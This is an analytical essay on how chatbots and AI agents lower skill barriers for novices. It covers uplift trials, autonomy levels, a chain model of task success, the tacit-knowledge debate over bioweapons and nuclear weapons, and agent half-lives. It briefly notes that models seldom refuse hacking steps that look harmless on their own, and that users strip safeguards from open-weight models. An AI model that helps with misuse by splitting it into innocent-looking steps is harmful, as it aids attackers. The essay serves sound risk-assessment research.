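# AI autonomy, step-by-step assistance and the skill barrier to misuse

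## AI agents, novices and the meaning of uplift

General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini help people do work they never trained for. A person can ask for instructions and follow them one step at a time, or give the whole job to an AI agent, a system that takes actions on a computer by itself. Someone who has never written code can get a working website either way. Someone who wants to do damage can ask for the same kinds of help, and AI companies, governments and academic researchers are trying to measure how much difference this help makes.

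### Answering and acting

All of these products run on an AI model, a program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn an input into an output, usually text. A chatbot lets a person exchange text with a model in a chat window, and any action in the world that follows is taken by a person. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools, so it can take actions and react to their results as well as write. Agent software, which researchers also call "scaffolding", is the code around the model that supplies the tools, a memory and a loop to act in.

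Definitions of an AI agent differ on how much supervision it has. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research for governments, includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition. That seems too strict, since *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such definitions, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. It is easier to define an agent as anything that acts, and to treat how much supervision it has as a separate question.

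A harmless example is the secretary of an amateur choir who has never built a website but wants a small one where people can sign up for concerts, with a database to store their names.

With step-by-step assistance, the secretary describes the goal to a chatbot, which replies with a list of smaller steps: rent space from a hosting company, create an empty database, write a page with a form on it, connect the form to the database, and test it. Breaking up a task like this is called decomposition. The secretary does the first step, reports back and gets more detail on the next. When the page shows an error, the secretary copies the message into the chat and tries whatever the chatbot suggests. The secretary carries out every step, and the chatbot's only information about the website comes from the secretary's reports.

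With delegation, the secretary describes the goal in a sentence or two and gives an agent access to the hosting account. The model proposes an action, such as creating a file. The agent software executes it and returns the result to the model as text, and the model proposes the next action. If the page fails to load, the error message also goes back to the model, and the secretary may never see it. Eventually the secretary gets a web address to look at. The secretary still has to state the goal, pay for the hosting and judge the result. Judging can be harder than it sounds, because most choir secretaries would not notice the fault in a form that looks fine but loses every tenth name.

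According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), chatbots often cause harm when people act on what the model wrote, whereas agents can cause it directly.

### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how much of a task a system carries out without a person deciding or approving each step. Engineers have long ranked systems by it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the car industry has its own levels for self-driving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, defined by the role left to the user.

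| Level | The user's role | What it means | The choir's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides. The agent helps on request and carries out nothing without the user's say-so. | The secretary works out the steps and asks the agent for one piece of code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan together and split the work. The user can take over at any point. | The secretary edits the plan, writes the text of the page and leaves the database to the agent. |
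| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over. | The agent builds the site and stops to ask what the form should collect. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a yes to a consequential action. | The agent asks for the hosting password, and for permission before the site goes public. |
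| 5 | Observer | The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all. | The secretary receives a finished site. |

(Some researchers argue that nobody should build level 5 agents at all.)

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy.

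Autonomy and capability are easier to separate in theory than in measurement. To find an agent's autonomy level, Feng and colleagues suggest running it first with no help, then adding user involvement until it passes some threshold of success. But a weak agent will fail alone however its developer designed it, so the procedure partly measures capability. This may not be a defect when assessing misuse, because the procedure comes close to measuring how little a person has to contribute to get the job done, which is what matters for misuse.

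Step-by-step assistance doesn't fit the scale neatly either. It resembles level 1 in that the person carries out every step, but a level 1 user is also supposed to do the long-term planning. The choir secretary can't do that, which is why the chatbot supplied the list of steps. A novice following instructions is therefore an operator only in name. Delegation fits the scale better. It covers levels 3 to 5, and level 2 is a mixture of the two.

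Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found products across the whole range. They placed chat assistants mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which click and type on web pages, at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, people set up an agent at level 1 or 2, but once running it often works at levels 3 to 5, started by an incoming email or a change in a database. ChatGPT Agent alone ranges from level 2 to level 4, and its users may not anticipate which of their requests will lead to real actions.

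The user's role can also be smaller in practice than on paper. According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate is not alarming in itself, but Anthropic took it as a sign that users were approving out of habit. The company made a mode without step-by-step approval the default on several subscription plans.

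Step-by-step assistance and delegation both seem to be common. In its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) classed 52% of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation. PPC Land, a trade news site, describes augmentation as collaboration in which the AI complements the user, and gives a figure of 53% for February 2026. These categories only roughly match step-by-step assistance and delegation, and the figures cover only one company's chat site.

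### Skill barriers, novices and dual use

The choir secretary can't build the website unaided because of a skill barrier, the knowledge and practised ability a person needs to complete a task. Some of that is in manuals. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down. When a web page comes up blank, an experienced developer has a fair idea which of twenty possible causes to check first, but might struggle to say why. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can now provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, which in laboratory science has long seemed to be the part of the barrier that no text could lower.

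Skill is only one of several barriers to misuse. For biological and chemical weapons, Bengio and colleagues also list acquiring equipment and obtaining regulated materials, and advice from a chatbot doesn't supply the equipment or the materials.

A novice is a person without training in the task's field, so a good programmer is a novice in a biology laboratory. Studies define the term differently. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Their participants included people with backgrounds in English and philosophy, as well as science and engineering students who could program, and some had experience evaluating and prompting language models. A result about "novices" may therefore not apply to somebody who is new to both biology and computers. Who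 counts as a novice also matters for policy, because several AI developers refer to novices in their safety commitments. Researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly enables people with little prior knowledge or mainly makes experts more efficient.

Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The skills used to build the choir's sign-up form would also help somebody build a fake bank page. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes the strong claim that an AI capability is "value neutral" and becomes risky only through the intentions and actions of its user. If so, nobody can remove a capability's harmful uses and keep the rest, so safeguards have to focus on requests and people.

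A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse, such as a model's refusal to answer, monitoring of conversations, account bans or identity checks. Most of these depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and run the model elsewhere. The developer then cannot monitor conversations or ban users, and users can remove many of the safeguards inside the model.

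### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people do with AI than comparable people do without it. The comparison group, which usually has ordinary internet access, matters because libraries, search engines and video tutorials already help novices a great deal. Uplift excludes whatever a person could have done with those.

A model's own test score doesn't measure how much the model helps novices. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 on an exam about websites and databases. A researcher then recruits 200 people who have never built a website and gives them a day to produce a working sign-up page. Half can use the internet but no AI, and the other half can use both the internet and the model. In one scenario, 60 of the internet group and 63 of the AI group might succeed, because good tutorials exist and most people find them. In another, 10 might succeed with the internet alone and 50 with the model.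 The exam score is 90 in both scenarios, but the model added almost nothing in the first and multiplied the number of successes by five in the second.

A model's test score can overstate the uplift it gives a novice. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them, which suggests that people were not getting as much from the models as they could. A score can also understate uplift, because most tests take a single answer from a model, while a person can question it for hours, compare several models and correct course.

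To separate these effects, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend measuring three things on the same task: people with conventional tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Where the concern is harm, they express uplift as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI).

A value of 1 means no uplift. The two outcomes of the website trial give values of 1.05 and 5. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny.

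The ratio is easy to read, but it hides the absolute success rates. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 18% to 90% are both fivefold, yet after the first most people still fail and after the second most succeed. In a small study, the ratio can also be infinite by chance. If one person in fifty could do the task unaided, a comparison group of twenty would contain no such person about two times in three.

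Most of the stronger evidence comes from randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to have AI access or not, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. Results usually come with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. AI fairly clearly improved accuracy, but the size of the improvement is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

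Keeping AI away from the comparison group now takes extra work because search engines put AI answers above their results. Zhang and colleagues had to steer their internet-only participants to a plain results tab. Researchers must also choose whether to measure progress or end-to-end completion, which means finishing every step of a task. A study can find that people with AI got further without finding that more of them finished. This difference matters because a half-finished website or weapon is mostly useless.

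*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some organisations reserve the word "uplift" for help to bad actors, while others apply it to any improvement in human performance. It recommends the neutral term "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes that AI helps. The objection is fair, since the measured effect can be zero or negative. The idea also applies outside misuse. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised study of people reproducing the results of published papers, in which working with an agent shortened the job and helped them recover when they got stuck. The study had only five participants and twenty papers, so it is weak evidence about researchers in general.

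### Three claims to test

These terms make three claims about AI and the skill barrier precise enough to check. One is that step-by-step assistance lowers the barrier, so that novices with a chatbot complete tasks that comparable novices with only the internet do not. A trial can test this directly if the task is harmless. If the task is dangerous, for legal and ethical reasons researchers usually have to substitute a safe task that resembles it, and performance on the substitute may not carry over to the real task.

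The next claim is that autonomy lowers the skill barrier further, because a person who could never follow the steps can still state a goal. The direct test would compare people using an agent with people using a chatbot. Tests of agents working alone are cheaper but provide less direct evidence, because they leave out the person who has to notice when the result is wrong.

The last claim is that the same change also increases the benefits, and by the same mechanism. For example, the choir gets its website, and a scientist gets an analysis that used to require a programmer. Testing this claim requires studies of ordinary work that measure how much beginners and experts each gain.

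## Why step-by-step help lets a novice complete a long task

An experienced web developer building a choir's sign-up page knows the steps and their order, how to carry out each one, how to tell when one has gone wrong, and how to fix it. The choir secretary starts with almost none of this knowledge. A chatbot can supply much of it, though some parts better than others. How often the secretary finishes the page depends heavily on what they must still do alone.

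### What manuals leave out

A decent manual covers the order of the steps and how to carry them out, but manuals tend to be much worse at dealing with errors. Carroll, Smith-Kerker and colleagues (1987), in *The Minimal Manual*, studied people learning to use an office word processor, and complained that manual writers typically assume learners won't make mistakes. The learners made many. Often they carried out a step and went on to the next without checking that it had worked, so the manual no longer matched what was on the screen. Many then switched the machine off and started again, which caused new problems.

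Better written instructions fix some of this. In earlier work, the same group replaced a manual with a set of cards about an eighth as long, which included checkpoints and ways to recover from errors. People using the cards spent less than half as much time learning, made half as many errors and recovered from more of them. Written instructions can therefore help with errors, but their author has to guess which ones readers will make, and a web page can fail in more ways than readers would be willing to read about.

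An interactive assistant doesn't need the guess. The secretary pastes in the error message, and the reply concerns this website and this fault. The secretary can also ask what a word means, or say that the button in step four doesn't exist. And a chatbot can produce a list of steps for a job that nobody has written a manual for. (That applies to harmful jobs too, and experiments on hacking tasks have found that models seldom refuse steps that look harmless on their own.)

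### What tutors do

The psychologists Wood, Bruner and Ross studied this kind of help in *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (1976), which describes how an adult helps a small child through a task the child can't manage alone. They called this "scaffolding", which is unrelated to the agent software of the same name. The adult handles the parts that are beyond the child so that the child can concentrate on the rest.

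*Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)*, which takes its list from a 1990 book by Rogoff, lists six things the tutor does. The tutor gets the child interested, simplifies the task, keeps the child working towards the goal, points out where the child's work differs from the ideal, controls frustration, and demonstrates how to do the task properly. Some of these match parts of the developer's knowledge quite closely. Simplifying deals with the order of the steps, demonstrating with execution, and pointing out differences with spotting errors. But half the list is about keeping the child motivated. A technical account of a task easily leaves this out, and it probably matters for adults as well, since many amateurs give up on building a website after the page repeatedly comes up blank.

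Good tutors also give more help after a failure and less after a success. This rule, described by Wood and Wood (1999) in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, is simple but hard to follow. If about three increasingly explicit hints don't work, the tutor gives the answer or demonstrates the next step. A human tutor can do this partly by seeing when a learner is confused. A computer program gets very little of that information, so its designers usually leave it to the learner to ask for help.

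Wood and Wood cite earlier research on face-to-face tutoring which suggests that the learners who most need help may be the least likely to realise it. In their own study, 42 pupils aged 14 and 15 learned some algebra from a program that gave hints on request. Among the pupils who began with little knowledge, those who tended to ask for help did better and those who made many errors did worse. Neither pattern held for pupils who began with more knowledge. This is a small correlational study of schoolchildren, but a chatbot also largely depends on the user to ask for help. For example, it can explain how to fix a form that loses every tenth name, but only if somebody notices that names are missing.

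Human tutors wait less. In *Tutoring*, Merrill, Reiser and colleagues (1994) recorded everything students and their tutor said while the students learned a programming language. They concluded that tutors succeed by taking a very active part in leading the problem solving.

*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven experiments in which students covered the same physics either in dialogue with a human or computer tutor or by studying a text. Dialogue was much better when beginners worked on material meant for students who had already taken college physics, but it had no reliable advantage when the material suited the student's level. If this carries over to chatbots, a chatbot should add little to a good beginner's tutorial and a lot to documentation that experts wrote for each other. Many specialised tasks, unlike building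 a simple website, have no good beginner's tutorial.

Students also learn more when feedback comes at each step rather than only at the end. VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, reviewed many studies comparing tutoring with no tutoring and measured the gains in standard deviations (a unit for how widely students' scores spread). Computer tutors that commented only on the final answer produced an average gain of 0.31, compared with 0.76 for those that commented on each step and 0.79 for human tutors. VanLehn's explanation is that a student who hears only that the answer is wrong has to search a long line of reasoning for the mistake, while a student who gets feedback on a single step has little to search. Feedback on units smaller than a step brought no clear further benefit.

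These experiments mostly measured what students had learned. Someone who wants a website, or wants to do damage, only needs to finish the task once and may learn nothing from it, so the effect sizes can't be read directly as changes in the chance of finishing.

### The chain model

A simple model connects help at each step with the chance of finishing. Suppose that a task has n steps, that every one of them must succeed, and that p₁ is the chance of succeeding at step 1, p₂ at step 2 and so on. If the steps are independent of each other, the chance of finishing is

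P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Suppose the choir's website takes ten steps, and a secretary using only the internet has an 80% chance of completing each one. Then P is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. If a chatbot raises the chance at each step to 90%, P rises to about 35%. A modest improvement at each step more than triples the number of secretaries who finish the website. The effect grows with the length of the task. Over twenty steps, the same improvement raises P from about 1% to 12%, roughly a tenfold increase.

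This is the main theoretical reason to expect step-by-step assistance to matter for long tasks. But the same formula also gives a reason to expect disappointment. Fix one of the ten steps at 5%, perhaps because it needs a skill that the chatbot can't convey, and vary the help with the other nine:

| Chance at each of the other nine steps | Chance of finishing if the tenth step is equally easy | Chance of finishing if the tenth step stays at 5% |
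|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 35% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 5% |

However good the help elsewhere, the whole can't exceed 5%. This is the limiting step.

A limiting step needn't involve skill; it can be acquiring equipment or materials. It also caps the chance of finishing only while it is necessary. If the step the secretary has a 5% chance of completing is setting up the database by hand, buying a ready-made database from a hosting company removes that step, and the chance of finishing the task jumps.

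*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a small trial in which each day's work depended on the day before. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a safe three-day exercise with bacteria, five with ChatGPT and the internet and five with the internet alone. In the internet-only group, four of the five passed the first day, one of those four passed the second, and that person also passed the third. In the ChatGPT group, all five passed the first day, three passed the second, and all three passed the third. Multiplying each group's daily pass rates gives the share who finished at the first attempt, which was 20% with the internet alone and 60% with ChatGPT. Five of the six people who failed did so on the second day, which was also when the two groups differed most. Because each group had only five people,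 and experts were available to help anyone who was stuck, the results are more useful as an example of how pass rates multiply than as a measure of AI's effect.

### Trying again

So far every step has had one attempt. In practice the secretary who breaks something tries again. If each try succeeds with chance p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

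If each try at a step has a 50% chance of success, a person allowed three tries will complete the step 87.5% of the time, since the chance of three failures in a row is one in eight. With one try at each step, that person has about one chance in a thousand of finishing a ten-step task. With up to three tries at each step, the chance is 26%.

Retries only help if the secretary notices the failure. Suppose the secretary notices only half of all failures, and the rest ruin the project because the secretary builds on a broken step. A step with a 50% chance of success on each try then succeeds within three tries about 66% of the time instead of 87.5%. The chance of completing all ten steps falls from 26% to 1.5%, even though the secretary is just as able to carry out each step. That is why recognizing errors deserves as much attention as instructions, and why the learners who went on without checking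 did so badly with their manuals.

Retries also take time and sometimes materials. Reloading a web page takes a second, and the secretary can do it all evening. When a try takes three days or uses up materials that are hard to replace, even a person who notices every failure may get only one or two tries. A step with a 5% chance of success is likely to need many tries in any case. Three tries raise the chance only to 14%, and it takes fourteen to get past 50%.

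### When steps aren't independent

The product formula is always exact if each probability is measured among people who succeeded at all the earlier steps, so that p₂ is the chance of succeeding at step 2 among those who succeeded at step 1. The daily pass rates at Los Alamos are of this kind. Measuring each step separately, on a new group of people, and multiplying the results can give the wrong answer because the steps aren't independent.

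If novices vary a lot in skill, multiplying average success rates makes long tasks look harder than they are. Suppose half of all secretaries are handy and succeed at 99% of steps, while the other half succeed at 61%. The average is still 80%, but about 90% of the handy ones finish the task and fewer than 1% of the others do. Overall, around 46% finish, compared with the 11% that the simple formula gives. The formula also underestimates success when people learn as they go, because a person who has fixed one database error will probably fix the next one faster.

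Step-by-step help works less well when faults stay hidden. A bad choice at step two may pass every check until step nine, when good work can no longer fix it. Asking again is also not much use if the same mistake comes back. While designing their study, the Los Alamos researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound, and it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The researchers switched to a different model, which seemed to fix the problem, although its long answers slowed people down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that a confidently wrong answer in a laboratory can waste hours and lead people to improvise unsafely.

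If only 5% of people ever get past a necessary step, at most 5% finish the task, whether or not the steps are independent. How much step-by-step help matters therefore depends a good deal on whether harmful tasks contain such limiting steps and whether a chatbot can help people get past them.

### The argument over tacit knowledge

The best-known reason to think they do is tacit knowledge, which is know-how passed down through traditions and learned practices. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post, traces the idea in the natural sciences to Michael Polanyi, who argued in 1966 that science relies on such know-how as well as on explicit methods.

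*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) applies the idea to nuclear weapons. If designing them depends on knowledge that exists only in people, and those people die without training successors, then nuclear weapons will, in a qualified sense, have been uninvented. Their newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, uses the everyday example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do, hardly anyone can explain, and nobody teaches with a long list of instructions. Their historical evidence comes from attempts to reproduce the American bomb. In 1945 a spy gave Soviet physicists a detailed description of the design. They were excellent physicists and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several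 British scientists had worked on the American project.

This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of know-how. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, producing the nuclear material in a country wrecked by war took an enormous effort, which would have slowed even a team with perfect instructions. They also say their research doesn't rule out that people willing to take short cuts could make a crude device fairly quickly.

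In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) extended the argument to biology. She studied past state and terrorist programmes and found that success required good management and division of work as well as information and expertise. Secrecy made this harder because it stopped people from sharing what they knew. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes Soviet production sites that received extensive instructions and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon. They still couldn't produce it until the designers came to help in person, and one site took five years.

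She argues in the same article that a chatbot's instructions and troubleshooting only add explicit knowledge, and that a user without a grounding in the field can't tell which parts are wrong. Even correct instructions have to be adapted to local equipment and conditions. She also objects to treating tacit knowledge as a collection of tips that someone could write down. Some of it belongs to individuals who don't know they have it, and some belongs to teams and largely disappears when they break up. Each stage of a programme also needs different skills, which somebody has to fit together.

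*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, includes a story that fits the chain model rather well. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked former weapons scientists whether a terrorist group could do what they had done, and they said it would be easy. Then she asked them to go through the whole process stage by stage. At each stage they thought of something else the group would need to know, and by the end they had changed their minds. An expert's first answer probably reflects how easy each step feels to the expert. A novice's chance of finishing depends on multiplying the odds of success at every step, which people don't do well by intuition.

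In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that tacit knowledge is overstated as a barrier. They see it as a set of separate abilities, and argue that a language model can put guidance on many of them into words, at which point the knowledge is no longer tacit. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who completed long and difficult chemistry for an attack, relying heavily on the internet. He made choices that no instructions had settled for him and solved unexpected problems by himself. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged their guidance accurate. They conclude that developers who rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier in their safety assessments are underestimating the risk.

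The Norwegian case shows that a determined novice can acquire practical skill without a teacher, which a strong version of the tacit-knowledge argument would rule out. It can't show how often this happens. People who try something similar and give up rarely become case studies, so one success is compatible with a chain of steps that fails 99 times in 100. The case also comes from chemistry, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks biology leaves less room for error because living organisms are unpredictable. Accurate guidance in the conversations with AI models is necessary for helping a novice, but it doesn't show that a novice would succeed with it.

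The historical cases on the other side also have limits. The Soviet engineers had documents and, eventually, visiting colleagues, but nothing in between, such as an adviser who could answer questions at any hour about whatever had just gone wrong. Those programmes also had to meet a state's standards for weapons, which may be higher than an attacker's.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This covers both knowledge that nobody has written down yet and knowledge that perhaps nobody can. Manuals often omit know-how such as an experienced developer's habit of checking the database password first, but anyone can write it down, and a chatbot trained on years of forum posts may well pass it on. A person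 mostly learns how hard to press, or how a healthy cell culture looks, by doing it many times, and a chatbot can at most make that practice more efficient. Brent and McKelvey seem right about the developer's habit, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about the cells. Neither the historical cases nor the conversations show which kind of knowledge is the limiting step in a given task.

### Two predictions

If the chain model and the tacit-knowledge argument are both right, AI may help novices get further without visibly helping more of them finish. Suppose a trial of the same ten steps has 75 people in each group, and the success rate on the ninth step is stuck at 5%. If the rate on each of the other steps is 80% with the internet and 90% with AI, about 13 people in the internet group and 32 in the AI group would reach the ninth step, which is a clear difference. But the expected number who finish is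 0.5 in the internet group and 1.5 in the AI group, and a trial of that size can't distinguish those. Someone who counted only finished websites would probably report that AI had no benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a laboratory trial, where AI users were ahead at nearly every step but no more likely to finish.

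The other prediction is that help matters most where written advice can replace practice. Software is close to the ideal case. The chatbot's code is often the finished work, so the secretary can paste it in without being able to write any. Many failures produce an error message that the secretary can copy back to the chatbot, and another try takes seconds. In a laboratory the person still has to do the work by hand, the warning signs may be a colour or a texture that a beginner doesn't know to mention, and a failed attempt can take days. The same chatbot should therefore provide more uplift for computer tasks than for laboratory ones, and within laboratory work it should provide more for planning than for work at the bench. If novices gained just as much at the bench, that would be strong evidence for Brent and McKelvey's view.

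## Why greater autonomy raises usefulness and misuse risk together

A novice who follows a chatbot's instructions still has to carry out every step, notice every error and spend an evening on the task. An agent takes over most of that work, so a choir secretary and somebody building a fake bank page would want one for the same reason.

### What an agent replaces

To finish a long task alone, an agent has to plan the steps, carry them out with tools and recover when one goes wrong. Planning and recovery replace the operator's skill, because they supply an experienced developer's knowledge to an operator who lacks it. Tool use replaces the operator's labour, since the agent types the commands. If the agent recovers well enough that nobody has to watch it, it also replaces the operator's attention.

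Agents have improved at all of this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compared failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with failed runs by a newer model. The newer model used tools much better and was more likely to change course after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. Agents still struggled in "messier" settings, where feedback was unclear or they had to look for information they had not been given.

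The saving in attention shows up in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed how people use the company's coding agent. New users let the agent work without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they hadn't stopped supervising. They had mostly stopped checking each action in advance, and stepped in when something looked wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. (This was mostly programming, where running the code is a cheap way to check it.)

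None of these savings depends on the operator's intent. The fix for a database error is the same whether the form collects concert bookings or stolen passwords. A model can refuse a request when its harmful purpose is apparent, but often it isn't. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks how best to hack a particular network, and who might be a criminal or the professional whose job is to protect it. A developer who improves an agent's planning for the professional also improves it for the criminal, unless something other than the agent's ability distinguishes the two.

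### What delegation does to the chain

In the chain model, the secretary finishes the ten-step website about 11% of the time, while a developer with a 99% chance at each step finishes about 90% of the time. With an agent, the person only has to describe the goal, set up the account and judge the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the secretary has a 95% chance of getting each of those three steps right, the developer has a 99% chance, and the agent builds a working site half the time for either. The secretary now finishes 43% of the time and the developer 49%. Skill still matters, but at fewer steps, so lacking it lowers the chance of success much less.

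The real gap is probably wider than that. A developer can rescue a half-built site and is far more likely to notice the form that loses every tenth name. Delegation also removes only the steps that an agent can do through software. The person still has to do any step that needs materials or manual skill, and that step still limits the whole task.

### Half-lives

An agent's chance of success depends heavily on the length of the task. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the length of task that an agent completes half the time. In early 2025 that length was 59 minutes for the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it had been doubling about every seven months. (It has been growing for hacking tasks as well.)

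The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model fits these results fairly well. Suppose that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% length is its half-life. For a task of length t and an agent with half-life h,

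P = 0.5^(t/h).

An agent with a half-life of one hour finishes a four-hour task about 6% of the time, because its chance of success halves with each hour of task length. An agent with a half-life of eight hours finishes the same task about 71% of the time. Going from one to eight hours takes three doublings, or 21 months at METR's rate. On a fifteen-minute task, the same progress raises the success rate from 84% to 98%, so an improvement that many users would hardly notice on short tasks can make long ones feasible.

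Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. For the same reason, an agent reaches 90% reliability only on tasks about a seventh as long as its half-life, and 99% only on tasks about a seventieth as long. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks work as the chain model describes, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

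The model fits people poorly. The people in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts about 0.4% at twelve hours, but they were still above 20%. It turned out to fit agents less well than Ord had thought, too. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate after a new analysis of the data. The revised curve has a second parameter, k, which sets how the failure rate changes during a task:

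P = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

If k is 1, this is the old model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Most agents have a k of about 0.6, and people have about 0.37. Agents therefore do better on long tasks than the old model predicts, and worse on short ones:

| Length of task | Half-life of 1 hour, constant rate | Half-life of 1 hour, k = 0.6 | Half-life of 8 hours, constant rate | Half-life of 8 hours, k = 0.6 |
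|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 98% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 92% | 82% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 71% | 63% |
| 16 hours | under 0.01% | 3% | 25% | 35% |

With the revised curve, the longer half-life makes success on the four-hour task about three times as likely, compared with eleven times under the old model. That is still a large increase, but predictions of misuse based on the old model's 6% and 71% would overstate it.

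It isn't clear why the failure rate appears to fall. Agents might become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, or the tasks might differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of fifteen minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. It then completes about 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. A constant failure rate fitted to the one-hour result would predict only 4% for four-hour tasks. The average failure rate therefore appears to fall even though the rate is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves of this kind can't distinguish between the two explanations, or even rule out a failure rate that rises during each task.

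Zhao also tested whether the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, as all these models assume. In four experiments with two open-weight models, asking for twice as many steps made them less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists of material in the instructions. The tasks were artificial, but the result is a reason to doubt that a long task is the same as several short ones in a row.

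Differences between tasks also affect retries. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Rerunning an agent on a task it has failed therefore helps less than the retry formula suggests.

There is also little data on the tasks where misuse would matter most. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. A computer can score the tasks, and nobody is trying to stop the agent from completing them.

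### Expected successes

A success rate says nothing about how many people try. For that, a simple formula is useful:

expected successes = willing people × share able × attempts each × chance of success.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to commit a computer crime, 1% of them have the skill to try, each of those makes two attempts a year, and 10% of attempts succeed. The expected number of successes a year is 1,000 × 1% × 2 × 10% = 2. Now suppose that agents let 10% of the people try, and that attempts take so little effort that each person makes twenty a year. The expected number rises a hundredfold, to 1,000 × 10% × 20 × 10% = 200, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. One factor of ten comes from agents replacing skill, and the other from agents replacing labour and attention.

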